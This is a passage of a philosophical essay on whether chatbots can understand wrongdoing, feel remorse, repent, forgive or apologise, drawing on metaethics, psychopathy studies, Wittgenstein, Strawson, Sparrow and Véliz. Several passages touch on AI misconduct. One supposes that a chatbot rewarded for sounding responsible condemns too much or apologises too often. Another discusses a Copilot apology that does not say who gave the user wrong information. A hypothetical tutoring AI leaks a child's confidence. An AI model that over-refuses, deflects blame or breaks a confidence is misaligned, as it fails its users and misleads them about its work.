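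Chatbots can now pass an examination of this kind, on sonnets and on apologies. Turing's reply works against anyone who denies that machines have feelings only because nobody can observe them. But Jefferson also cared about why the machine writes what it writes. Remorse is often a good explanation for a colleague's apology, but Copilot's training explains its "really sorry" equally well whether or not it felt anything. Turing admitted a mystery about consciousness, but thought he could answer his own question without solving it. His approach is harder to accept for remorse, which most people take to be partly a feeling.

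### Computers that do not care

In 1979 the American philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains that he meant computers have no sense of self, so nothing that happens can make them feel diminished or enlarged. People feel diminished when they are guilty, ashamed or embarrassed, and Haugeland thought some of what they say makes sense only to a listener capable of the same feelings. He used translation as a test, since a translator has to see what is embarrassing about certain stories to put them into German.

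Suppose a man tells his dinner guests that he once sent a long letter of condolence to a neighbour whose husband turned out to be alive. He broke no rule and hurt nobody, but he still blushes about it. A listener who did not understand why would miss the point of the story.

Haugeland's argument has done badly as a prediction, because chatbots now translate such stories well. They seem able to choose the right words without any embarrassment of their own, because they learned from text written by people who felt it. His followers can answer that caring changes what understanding is, rather than just improving a translation, because a person with something to lose hears "you owe her an apology" as a demand on herself. This answer protects the view from the evidence about translation but makes it harder to test, since we can no longer use it to predict what an uncaring chatbot would get wrong.

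The demand for feeling is also a little odd. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* points out that philosophers used to deny minds to animals because animals cannot do mathematics, and now deny minds to machines because machines lack the emotion and perception that animals have. Still, understanding wrongdoing may take both kinds of ability. A dog that slinks away from a chewed shoe seems to feel something, but few people think it understands wrongdoing, since it cannot tell an accident from a mistake. A chatbot can explain that difference but, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing about wrongdoing.

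### Judging without being moved

Metaethics has a more precise argument for the same conclusion, based on the amoralist, someone who uses moral words correctly but is completely unmoved by them.

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has at least some motivation not to do it.
2. The amoralist calls the same acts wrong as other people do, but has no such motivation.
3. So the amoralist does not sincerely judge those acts wrong.
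4. The best explanation is that he has not mastered the concept of wrongness, however well he uses the word.
5. If a chatbot is equally unmoved, it has not mastered the concept either.

The first step is motivational internalism. Externalists, who reject it, hold that a moral judgement moves a person only together with a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains that internalists typically say a real amoralist is impossible and that anyone who looks like one is not making moral judgements at all.

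People who hold this view have to explain what someone without moral concern is doing when he calls an act wrong. The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that he uses the word in "inverted commas", meaning roughly that other people call the act wrong. An atheist who guides tourists round a temple does something similar when she tells them a spring is holy. Hare's description seems to fit chatbots well, since they learned the word from a vast record of what people call wrong. On his account, a chatbot that tells a hedge fund manager it would be wrong to raise the price of a medicine means roughly that other people would call it wrong.

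In 1994 the Australian philosopher Michael Smith supported the internalists by comparing the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who wears a device that presses on her skin in a different way for each colour. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone who can see. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered the word "red", and others that she has not, because she has never had the experience of seeing red. Smith argued that her reliability cannot settle the matter, since both sides accept that she is reliable. In the same way, the amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" cannot show that he has mastered the concept.

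The comparison is a good answer to anyone who infers understanding directly from a chatbot's correct verdicts. But it does not show that motivation matters to understanding "wrong" in the way that sight matters to understanding "red". Seeing red shows a person how tomatoes look. It is less obvious that wanting to avoid an act shows anyone anything about the act. Internalists could reply that the horror people feel at cruelty does reveal something about it, but this claim is close to what they set out to prove.

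Smith knew that the comparison did not settle the dispute, and he gave another argument. Good people's motives tend to follow their moral judgements. If a friend persuades a good person that she ought to vote for the other party, she will normally come to want to. Externalists can explain this only by saying that she has a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that good people care directly about things such as honesty and other people's welfare, and that caring about these things only because they are right makes a fetish of morality. A wife would not much like an apology from a husband who cared about having hurt her only because it was wrong. The objection has some force, but people who are unsure what they owe each other often want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and that does not seem cold.

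In the 1980s the American philosopher David Brink replied to the internalists that the amoralist understands morality perfectly well. People ask why they should care about being moral, and philosophers have tried to answer them since Plato. The question would be confused if nobody could recognise a moral demand and remain indifferent to it. The amoralist may also conclude that a custom all his neighbours approve of is wrong, and still not care. Hare's inverted commas do not fit this case, because the amoralist has no one else's use of "wrong" to report. Nor would they fit a chatbot that gave good reasons for condemning a practice its training text never criticised.

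Depression raises a different problem for the first step. Suppose a woman has been cruel to her brother and knows she ought to ring him. A year ago she would have done it the same evening, but now she is severely depressed and feels no motivation to. It is hard to believe that she has forgotten what cruelty is. Smith allowed for such cases by weakening the first step, so that people who judge an act wrong are motivated to avoid it unless they are irrational in practical matters, as people with depression sometimes are. Other internalists claim only that people who make such judgments are motivated in normal conditions.

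The weaker versions are more plausible, but they are hard to apply to chatbots, because we cannot say that a chatbot is unmoved until we know what being moved would involve for it. The depressed woman's judgements used to move her and probably will again when she recovers, whereas a chatbot has no healthier state to return to. A chatbot also has little in common with the amoralist, who wants plenty of things but does not want to be good.

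### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths look like real amoralists. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) lists superficial charm, lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control among the traits of psychopaths. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote that he thought such patients could speak fluently of love or remorse, and at the right moments, without grasping what the words mean to other people. He compared the condition to a language disorder that leaves speech intact but removes its meaning. People make similar claims about chatbots, so it matters whether Cleckley was right.

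The best-known test comes from research on children that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s. He asked them about breaking moral rules, such as by hitting another child, and about breaking conventions, such as by wearing pyjamas to school. By the age of four, most children say that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. They treat the wrongness of hitting as independent of authority.

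James Blair gave a version of this test to prisoners in 1995. He compared ten psychopaths of normal intelligence with ten other offenders, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. They heard eight playground stories, four about moral offences and four about conventional ones, and said whether each act was permissible and whether it would be permissible if the teacher allowed it. The other offenders drew the usual distinction between the two kinds of act, but the psychopaths answered the same way about both.

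Internalists welcomed the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine's conclusion that psychopaths "do not mean what the rest of us mean when using moral terms". If so, a psychopath who calls murder wrong but is unmoved by it has not really judged it wrong, and is not a counterexample to internalism. Victor Kumar concluded more cautiously that psychopaths have a partial grasp of moral concepts. In Greenberg's terms, they would possess the concept of wrongness without mastering it.

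According to Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, however, the psychopaths tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed them. This does not fit these philosophers' argument, because psychopaths who thought that all wrongs were just breaches of somebody's rules should have said that hitting was fine whenever the teacher permitted it. Blair himself suggested that prisoners who hoped for release might want to show how well they had learned the rules. A chatbot whose developers reward it for sounding responsible could come to condemn too much, or apologise too often, for a roughly similar reason.

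Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison, and made them choose between fixed answers to make it harder to give whatever answers looked best. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told moral offences from conventional ones, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

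Their sample was much larger than Blair's, so their result deserves more weight. But it shows at most that psychopaths can sort offences correctly, which they could do by recalling which acts other people treat as moral matters, as in Hare's inverted-commas use. The test is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children stopped drawing the usual distinction when the moral and conventional offences seemed equally serious to them. If children with normal feelings can fail the test, failing it is poor evidence that someone lacks the concept.

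Reviews of the wider evidence have found little sign that psychopaths' moral judgement is seriously impaired. Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong looked at six kinds of test in 2013 and concluded that any deficits seem subtle, far more so than psychopaths' behaviour would suggest. Marshall and colleagues later combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save several, and others asked them to rank reasons, such as those for or against stealing a drug to save a dying wife. None used Turiel's test. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to the first kind of question and at 0.10 with less advanced reasoning on the second. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the first kind and about 1 per cent for the second.

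Even the larger figure is doubtful evidence of poor understanding, because the answer counted as unusual was the utilitarian one, sacrificing one person to save more, and many moral philosophers would give it. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) also found only modest links among 191 undergraduates, but this is not independent support because the earlier analysis had already included those students' results.

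The evidence is mixed on whether psychopaths know right from wrong and just don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) supports that view, as its title suggests, but some experiments have found differences in judgement too. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes one that asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people knew society's standards but did not share them, psychopathy would affect only the answers about personal standards. The results suggested that differences in both personal standards and knowledge of society's standards contributed to the differences in judgement.

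People with psychopathic traits differ most clearly from others in their judgements about what a victim goes through. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, asked about causing fear separately from causing physical harm. Psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about causing fear but made little difference to those about physical harm. They think standard dilemmas miss this because people can answer them from abstract principles.

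Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did, and they attribute this to a failure to appreciate the victim's distress. But leniency is often right, as when a doctor's patient dies of an allergy that nobody could have foreseen. The psychopathic offenders may have reached that verdict easily because the victim's suffering did not incline them to blame the person who caused it.

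### How far the comparison with models holds

If psychopaths, who feel little guilt or empathy, can still recognise wrongs about as well as other people do, then recognising wrongs does not require ordinary moral feeling. That makes it harder to argue that a chatbot must be confused about wrongdoing because it has no remorse. But psychopaths still get angry, want things and mind being hurt. A psychopath can learn what an injury is from his own injuries, even if he is indifferent to other people's, so his case does not show that something with no feelings at all could understand wrongdoing.

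The evidence of a deficit in psychopaths does not carry over neatly to language models either. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* sets out Blair's explanation of how moral learning goes wrong. A child normally learns that hitting is bad because the victim's distress is unpleasant to her and so works as a punishment. Psychopaths have difficulty learning in this way. Language models instead get ready-made verdicts from their training text and from raters. A model might therefore be quite good at predicting that a threat will frighten someone, which psychopathic people seem to be worst at.

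A model's success on Turiel's test would also be weaker evidence of understanding than a prisoner's, since the model may have read the hitting and pyjamas examples together with the answers. Cleckley was troubled by the gap between how well his patients spoke and how they behaved, and a test of this kind cannot show whether a chatbot has a similar gap.

### Knowing from within

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, discusses artificial intelligence at greater length than any earlier papal document. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ on AI* (Esparza, 2026) quotes paragraph 99, which says that AI systems have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. According to the paragraph, they also do not know "from within" what love, friendship, work or responsibility mean. They can copy the way people talk and appear empathetic,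 but "they do not understand what they produce".

These are separate claims and need different support. Most people would find the claim about experience easiest to accept for present chatbots, although nobody has a test that could prove it. The remark about responsibility is closer to what Catholics call conscience, a judgement of reason by which a person recognises the moral quality of an act she is considering or has done. Experience alone does not provide this, since a baby feels pain but has no conscience. To know responsibility from within, a person presumably has to see an act as her own and herself as answerable for it. Copilot said it wanted to "help make things right" without establishing that it had done anything wrong, which at least fits the encyclical's description.

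The claim that AI systems do not understand what they produce is the boldest, and it does not follow from the other two. A celibate priest does not know marriage from within, but he may still give a couple good advice about forgiving each other, and few people would say that he doesn't understand his own advice. His case shows that a person can understand something fairly well without knowing it from within, although he has loved and quarrelled with other people and so has more to go on than a chatbot. Philosophers disagree about how far this kind of understanding can go. The encyclical's claim is most convincing if "understand" means the full understanding that comes from taking part in a human life.

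Esparza also reports the warning in paragraph 103 that compassion, mercy and forgiveness gradually disappear from view when automated systems make decisions about jobs, credit or access to services. This could happen even if the systems understood forgiveness, just as a bank clerk who understands it cannot overlook a missed payment without the authority to do so.

### Concern without feeling

Internalism requires motivation, which people do not always feel. A father who pulls his son out of the path of a car may feel nothing until the boy is safe. This raises the question of whether a machine could have functional concern, meaning internal states that play the same role as caring, whether or not the machine experiences caring.

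Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to improve a letter that would trick an elderly tenant into giving up her lease. A chatbot with functional concern would notice what the letter would do to her, even though the landlord had not mentioned it. It would treat the deception as a reason against helping, suggest an honest letter, and refuse if he insisted on the dishonest one. It would do the same if he reworded the request or if the tenant were unlikely to find out. A filter that blocked certain phrases might also stop the letter, but not because the letter would wrong the tenant. To find out whether any current model has functional concern, researchers would have to study its conduct and its internal activity, where they have already looked for representations of emotion.

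If what a state does is enough to make it a motivation, a chatbot like this would satisfy the first step of the internalists' argument and would not be an amoralist. In one respect it would be the opposite of Cleckley's patients, who had feelings of their own but were not moved by what happened to anyone else. So functional concern seems enough, or nearly enough, for understanding why it is wrong to trick the tenant.

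It is less likely to be enough for understanding remorse. The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita treats remorse as a way of recognising what one has done to another person, so on his view a chatbot that never felt remorse would be missing part of what there is to understand. Jefferson would still ask whether the chatbot was miserable about its mistakes, and Haugeland would ask whether anything mattered to it on its own account. A landlord who sends the letter may lose his good name and may have to pass the tenant on the stairs the next morning, but the chatbot that helps him write it faces neither consequence.

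## The view that only someone who lives among others can repent or forgive

Some philosophers think that repenting and forgiving exist only as parts of a shared life. For example, a landlord who has tricked his tenant out of her lease can avoid her eye when they meet, or he can knock on her door and offer the lease back. She can turn him away and then, weeks later, ask him in. A chatbot shares no such life with anyone, so on their view it can neither repent nor forgive, however well it uses the words.

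### A pattern in the weave of life

The idea owes most to the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) wrote that the word "grief" describes "a pattern which recurs, with different variations, in the weave of our life". A widow weeps at the funeral, laughs at a neighbour's joke the same week, and in the spring finds that she has bought two tickets for a concert. Her grief is the pattern these events form, and nobody could find it by examining a single afternoon. In *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations Part II*, Hauptli (2014) picks out two related questions that Wittgenstein asked: why it sounds queer to say that a man felt deep grief for a second, and whether a dog can believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow. A dog can wait by the door, but nothing it does would show that it expected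 him on one particular day rather than another.

Wittgenstein also remarked that a dog cannot be a hypocrite, but cannot be sincere either. A hypocrite fakes an attitude, and a sincere person has one he could have faked. Both are possible only among people who declare their feelings, have reasons to fake them, and sometimes catch each other faking. Wittgenstein thought that a dog trained to howl when it isn't hurt would not really be pretending, because those surroundings are missing. If chatbots are like dogs in this respect, it is a mistake to call Copilot's "really sorry" insincere, and equally a mistake to be touched by it.

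Repentance is a pattern that extends over a long time. Even if the landlord wept real tears at the tenant's door, he would not be repentant if he sent the same dishonest letter to her neighbour the next morning. Copilot's short exchange with its user included neither the past nor the later conduct that repentance requires, so on this approach nothing that happened inside the computer could have been repentance by itself.

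Deathbed repentance is a difficulty for this view, because the dying man has no future in which to prove himself. Wittgenstein's followers can reply that he has a long past with the people he wronged, and that we are judging how he would have behaved had he lived. That is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the view's demand. A chatbot that shuts down after one conversation might also meet the weaker demand, if there is some truth about how it would have behaved later.

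Wittgenstein's remarks can also support the opposite view of machines. *When sorry is the hardest game to play*, a set of slides for a talk on apologies by AI systems, suggests that his approach may help people tell proper machine apologies from improper ones without appealing to hidden mental states. If repentance is a pattern in what somebody does over months or years, a machine doesn't need a hidden mental state to repent, though it does need a history in which the pattern could appear.

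### People we quarrel with and people we manage

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how much people mind about one another's attitudes. If somebody treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will normally resent only the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. He thought that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that your attitude deserved resentment and partly to repudiate that attitude, and that to forgive is to accept the repudiation and forswear the resentment.

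Some pleas remove resentment by changing our view of the injury. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" suggest that the man showed no ill will this time, though we could still resent him on another occasion. Other pleas change our view of the man himself. "He's only a child" suggests that we should not respond to him as we would to a responsible adult. These pleas invite what Strawson called the objective attitude, in contrast to the participant attitude we take towards people we are involved with. Anderson and Gardner's *Education and Resentment* quotes his description of the objective attitude as seeing someone "perhaps, as an object of social policy". We may then manage, treat or train him. Strawson concluded that you may fight with such a person but cannot quarrel with him, a point discussed in teaching material from The Open University.

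People often take the objective attitude to chatbots. They respond to a bad answer by rewording the question, trying another product or reporting a fault. They also get angry, but Elizabeth Cargile Williams (2023), in *Rage Against the Machine*, argues that this anger is not yet a participant attitude. ChatGPT can imitate an exchange of moral expectations, but to take part in a real one it would have to reason with people and help shape the norms they share. Chatbots have become much better at reasoning since then, but the demand about norms is harder to meet. A flatmate accused of leaving the kitchen dirty can make the same accusation in return, and the quarrel may end with a new rule about the washing-up. A chatbot accused of carelessness may defend its answer or give way, but it is doubtful that it itself expects anything of the user.

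Strawson's contrast describes how people respond to one another, but it does not establish whom they ought to treat as participants. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports the philosopher Kate Manne's criticism that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power, and police the behaviour of vulnerable groups instead of tracking moral judgements. Slave owners were quick to resent insolence from the people they enslaved, but few would have thought to ask them for forgiveness. The enslaved could nonetheless forgive their owners or refuse to, so the ability to forgive cannot depend on other people's willingness to treat you as a participant. Anyone who wants to exclude machines has to point to something about the machines themselves.

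### Problems that belong to somebody

Robert Sparrow (2021) draws on Raimond Gaita's work on remorse in *Why machines cannot be moral*. He begins with Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors not to pursue further treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue treatment, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

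Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a reliable mechanic decide how to repair his car. Both are being sensible, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves they were not at fault. Adam cannot console himself this way. If he comes to think he made the wrong choice, his remorse will be about his own decision, however good the app's advice seemed at the time.

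Sparrow explains this with an idea from Gaita, that a moral problem belongs to a particular person. Nobody else can make Adam's decision for him, whereas anyone good enough at arithmetic could do Brian's calculation. Sparrow still thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers, so Adam cannot make his choice right just by approving of it. But a person's character and history can form part of the problem he faces, and they also affect how we judge his reasoning. For Gaita, shallow, sentimental or mean thinking is itself a way of getting a moral question wrong, while tiredness may cause a mistake in arithmetic without being part of the mistake.

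Sparrow accepts that Adam may ask for advice, and that asking can show how seriously he takes the decision. The most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice and learned from it. A sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Gaita describes people with this moral authority as standing behind their words. Sparrow argues that machines cannot do this because they have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake. They also lack the faces and bodies that help us tell a serious speaker from a glib one. He concludes that a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and can give moral advice only in the way a book can.

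Having a face seems less important than having lived a life. People receive serious moral help from letters by strangers they have never seen. Sparrow could reply that the strangers have faces, even if the reader cannot see them. But the letters carry weight mainly because of what the writers have lived through, and a face would only be further evidence of that.

Remorse is the most important part of Sparrow's argument. He thinks a machine could face a moral problem of its own only if we could make sense of it feeling remorse about its choice. We would have to understand how guilt could blight its life, how forgiveness could transform it, and how it could deserve pity for having become a wrongdoer. We usually see remorse in other people's faces without having to infer it, but Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubts about what lay behind that output.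 He thinks that if we can't distinguish real remorse from false remorse in a machine, we are not justified in attributing either to it.

Adam's story does not establish this conclusion. It shows that Adam cannot hand his decision to an app, but he could not hand it to his wisest friend either, and she certainly has moral problems of her own. Whether an app could have moral problems depends on the separate argument about remorse. In her reply, *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) accepts that ethics is too complex for us to assume that moral machines are possible. But she challenges some of Sparrow's premises, has different intuitions about his examples, and is cautiously optimistic about such machines.

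Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that critics like Sparrow do not always make clear whether they deny only that a machine could be a full moral agent, or also that it could reliably behave as morality requires. The argument about remorse supports the first claim. A machine that could not feel remorse might still keep confidences and refuse to help the landlord write his letter.

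### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz imagines zombies that give to charity and betray their friends without feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms behave like them in some ways.

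Suppose you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason. She thinks people must know what pain and pleasure are like, though they need not have felt every kind of pain. Somebody who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. To an AI that felt nothing, she argues, values would only be items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their importance.

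Sparrow and Véliz agree about present machines but would disagree about some imaginary ones. A philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing, could have a wife, look grief-stricken when she left, and have kept and broken promises for thirty years. For Véliz, it could not repent, because it would have no feelings. Sparrow has less reason to exclude it, since it would have the expressions and the place in daily life that he asks for, though he might well doubt that such a being could lack feelings. A conscious machine that had suffered pain but had never met anyone would have nothing like the life that Sparrow requires. It would meet Véliz's main condition, although she thinks a sentient machine would probably also need a body like ours.

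Véliz considers the objection that anything which behaves like a moral agent is one. She replies that programmers may never produce such behaviour, because a rule such as "do not make people cry" needs exceptions for vaccinating children and for countless other cases. This reply fits language models poorly, since they do not work mainly from rules written by programmers. She also replies that blaming algorithms would let the people who make and use them escape responsibility. That is a real danger, but it does not show that a machine could not be responsible. Its maker could still be to blame as well, just as an employer can share the blame for what an employee does.

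### Who may forgive

Even someone who can repent and forgive cannot forgive every wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a friend who announces that she has forgiven the Spanish Inquisitors for torturing heretics. She lacks standing, the position that entitles someone to perform a moral act. Fritz and Miller point out that a hypocrite may lack standing to blame you for being late and still blame you, whereas someone who lacks standing to forgive cannot forgive at all.

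Philosophers disagree about who, besides the direct victim, has standing to forgive. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred lies to Betty, and this makes her very late to collect her brother Todd. Betty can forgive the lie, and Todd can plausibly forgive Alfred too, because the lie indirectly wronged him. The case of Ted is more disputed. His adult daughter Maria can no longer communicate after an assault. Ted might try to forgive her attacker on her behalf, but he may not know what she would have wanted, and other relatives may disagree. Some philosophers think that people who were not wronged at all can forgive on their own behalf. This is more plausible if they are closely connected to the victim or the offender.

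A chatbot usually has none of these kinds of standing. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he stole from his mother before she died, and it replies, "You are forgiven." If only victims can forgive, the chatbot cannot forgive him, even if its reply comforts him. Suppose instead that a company has trained the chatbot on his mother's letters, and it replies in her style that she forgave him years ago. It might predict her answer better than his sister could, but predicting that she would have forgiven him is not the same as her forgiving him, and she never asked a chatbot to speak for her.

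### Whether anyone can wrong a machine

To forgive somebody on its own behalf, a machine would have to have been wronged. Damaging a machine is not enough to wrong it, since somebody who scratches a car wrongs the owner and not the car. Things would also have to be able to go well or badly for the machine, in a way that gave it a claim on other people.

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) makes an argument about empathy that also bears on forgiveness. She argues that ChatGPT has no emotions, no needs that anyone could meet, and no interests or values of the kind people have. On her account, it can produce sentences about love and care but does not prefer being loved to being unloved. If she is right, someone who insults ChatGPT may be behaving badly but does not wrong it, so it has nothing to forgive. She also cites ChatGPT's own statement that it cannot act out of love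 or compassion, but this is weak evidence because training could lead a system to say so whether or not it was true.

The clearest reason to think people could wrong a machine would be that it could feel pain. Some philosophers base a person's interests on what she wants instead of what she feels. On their view, a machine with desires of its own might have a complaint against a user who deliberately frustrated them. It would be harder to show that the desires were its own and not just goals a company had given it.

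Being wronged would still not be enough to make forgiveness possible. People can wrong a dog by beating it, but to forgive them, the dog would have to regard the beating as a wrong and then stop holding it against them. Wagging its tail the next day is not enough. A machine that could suffer might also be a victim without being able to forgive. Current chatbots can explain what a victim gives up when she forgives, but nobody has shown that they can be victims.

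### Whether a person can forgive a machine

Michael Nagenborg, a researcher at the University of Twente, raises the opposite question, whether a person could forgive a machine. In his example, which Science in the News reports, a self-driving car kills someone you love. You might be able to forgive a human driver, but it is less clear that you could forgive the car.

Bereaved relatives are at least indirect victims, so their standing to forgive the car is not the main obstacle. It is harder to say that the car did anything that calls for forgiveness. If forgiveness makes sense only where there is blame, and a car cannot be guilty, then nobody can forgive it. Some philosophers think we can forgive the innocent, but they have in mind people who could have done wrong, and a car may not be an agent at all.

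The car's lack of regret is a smaller problem than it seems. Beglin (2021) observes in *Unconditional Forgiveness and Normative Condescension* that we typically forgive people because they come to see that they acted wrongly, but sometimes forgive those who refuse to apologise. But even an unrepentant driver could have seen the wrong. Magnus and colleagues note that accepting an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable. A widower who stops being angry with the car may find peace, as a sailor's widow may stop being angry with the sea. He may still have to decide whether to forgive the engineers who released the car.

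"Forgive" also has a weaker sense that doesn't involve guilt. A critic can call a pianist's poor performance forgivable, and some philosophers think we can forgive people who let us down without wronging us. Users may forgive a chatbot's mistakes in roughly this sense and keep using it.

### Children, newcomers and machines that remember

If only participants can repent, it is puzzling how anyone becomes a participant. A two-year-old who bites her brother says sorry only because her parents tell her to. Strawson thought parents must compromise between the objective attitude and the participant one, with the balance shifting as the child grows. So the view has to allow for degrees of repentance and forgiveness.

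Adults who join a new community have less to learn. A woman who moves to a village where families settle feuds over a formal meal may not know whom to invite or when to speak, but she has quarrelled and made up with people before. A chatbot has plenty of information about such meals but no quarrels of its own to compare them with.

Treating a machine as a participant does not necessarily make it one. Children have long scolded and forgiven their dolls without making them participants. Scolding affects a two-year-old who has hurt her brother partly because she minds losing his company, and in time she comes to mind having hurt him. A user's reproach can change what a chatbot says next, but nobody has shown that the chatbot minds the reproach.

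Lasting memory would remove one difference between AI systems and people. Suppose a tutoring system has taught a girl called Priya for six years. In the second year, it told her teacher something she had said in confidence. It later admitted this to her without being asked, and has kept her secrets ever since, even when her teacher pressed it. The system has a past with Priya, and its later conduct fits its admission. Wittgenstein's followers would find it much harder to dismiss this as an isolated use of words.

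They could still point out that the company might erase the betrayal from the system's memory overnight, or copy the system a thousand times, leaving it unclear which copies had anything to repent of. They could also say that if Priya stopped confiding in the system, it might lose nothing it cared about. That is a serious objection, but it concerns whether anything matters to the system, which Véliz and Currie deny, rather than whether the system lives among others.

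### Whether the view defines machines out

Sparrow says that if machines had the expressions and the place in our lives that remorse requires, it might be unclear whether they were machines. A critic could reply that he has made his conclusion true by definition, because no invention could prove him wrong if a machine that repented would no longer count as a machine.

The charge is fair against that remark, but the rest of Sparrow's argument does not depend on it. He asks for a life history, an expressive face and body, and a place in people's daily lives. Engineers might one day build something with all three, whatever we call it. The demand for a face and body looks most like a prejudice in favour of human beings. A woman who can move only one eyelid after a stroke can still spell out her remorse letter by letter, and her family may have no doubt that she means it, because they know her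 and what she did.

The view is also more convincing about repenting and forgiving than about understanding what those words mean. A celibate priest can understand how couples forgive each other, though Wittgenstein's followers can answer that he has forgiven other people. If they are right, understanding forgiveness requires taking part in some practice of forgiving, but not necessarily the one a person is trying to understand.

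## Whether a chatbot's apology can do the work of an apology

People apologise to strangers as well as to people they are close to. If a man on a train spills coffee on your coat and says he is sorry, you have less reason to resent him, even if you never see him again. Helmreich (2015), in *The Apologetic Stance*, lists three facts that a theory of apology has to explain. First, a wrongdoer owes the apology to his victim and has to present it to her. Second, once he has made it, it stays made. Third, it improves his standing, because it gives her a reason to resent him less and sometimes to release him from any further duty to make amends.

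Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology, however well worded, is at most a "rote apology," like a bank's recorded message. A rote apology may have some value as a ritual of politeness, but after a serious injury it can be an insult.

### Twelve features of a serious apology

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology a categorical apology. In *I Was Wrong* (2008), he described twelve typical features of it. Magnus and colleagues summarise all twelve but apply only the twelfth to Copilot's reply to the user who lost $130. The other eleven are also easy to apply to the reply, though some of the verdicts are debatable.

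| Feature of a categorical apology | Copilot's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. Acknowledges the facts | Partly: it repeats the user's account, without any details of the question or the answer |
| 2. Accepts responsibility for the wrong | No: it mentions "incorrect information" but not who gave it |
| 3. Comes from the party responsible | Unclear: that could be Copilot, Microsoft or even the user |
| 4. Acknowledges each harm, without hiding a large wrong behind a small one | Partly: it mentions the lost money and the frustration |
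| 5. Identifies the moral principle that makes the harm wrong | No |
| 6. Shares that principle with the victim | No, since it identifies none |
| 7. Recognises the victim as a moral agent | Partly: it mentions the user's trust, but much as a shop might |
| 8. Conveys unconditional regret | Partly: it does not hedge, but it regrets the news and not the act |
| 9. Reaches the victim | Yes |
| 10. Commits the speaker to reform and redress | Partly: it offers a correct answer "this time" and unspecified help |
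| 11. Comes from the right intentions | No, if Copilot has no intentions |
| 12. Comes with sorrow, guilt or sympathy | No, according to Magnus and colleagues |

Better wording could make up much of the shortfall. Copilot could have replied that its earlier answer was wrong, that it should have warned the user how uncertain it was, and that anyone who gives advice about money owes people such a warning. That reply would have had the second and fifth features, at least in form. Llama came closer when it admitted that it should not have made its claims about copyright. But better wording could not give a chatbot sorrow or good intentions, or make it the party responsible.

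How much this matters depends on what the list is for. It might describe a cluster concept, in which each feature helps to make something an apology but none is necessary. Magnus and colleagues think Copilot's reply would then have too few features to be a genuine apology. However, when a man treads on your toe and says "Sorry, my fault", his words also have few of the features, and he has still apologised. Smith treats the list as a benchmark for how much an apology means. On that reading, as Magnus and colleagues accept, a chatbot's apology could be genuine but mean little. They therefore need other arguments to show that chatbots cannot apologise at all.

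### Doing something by saying it

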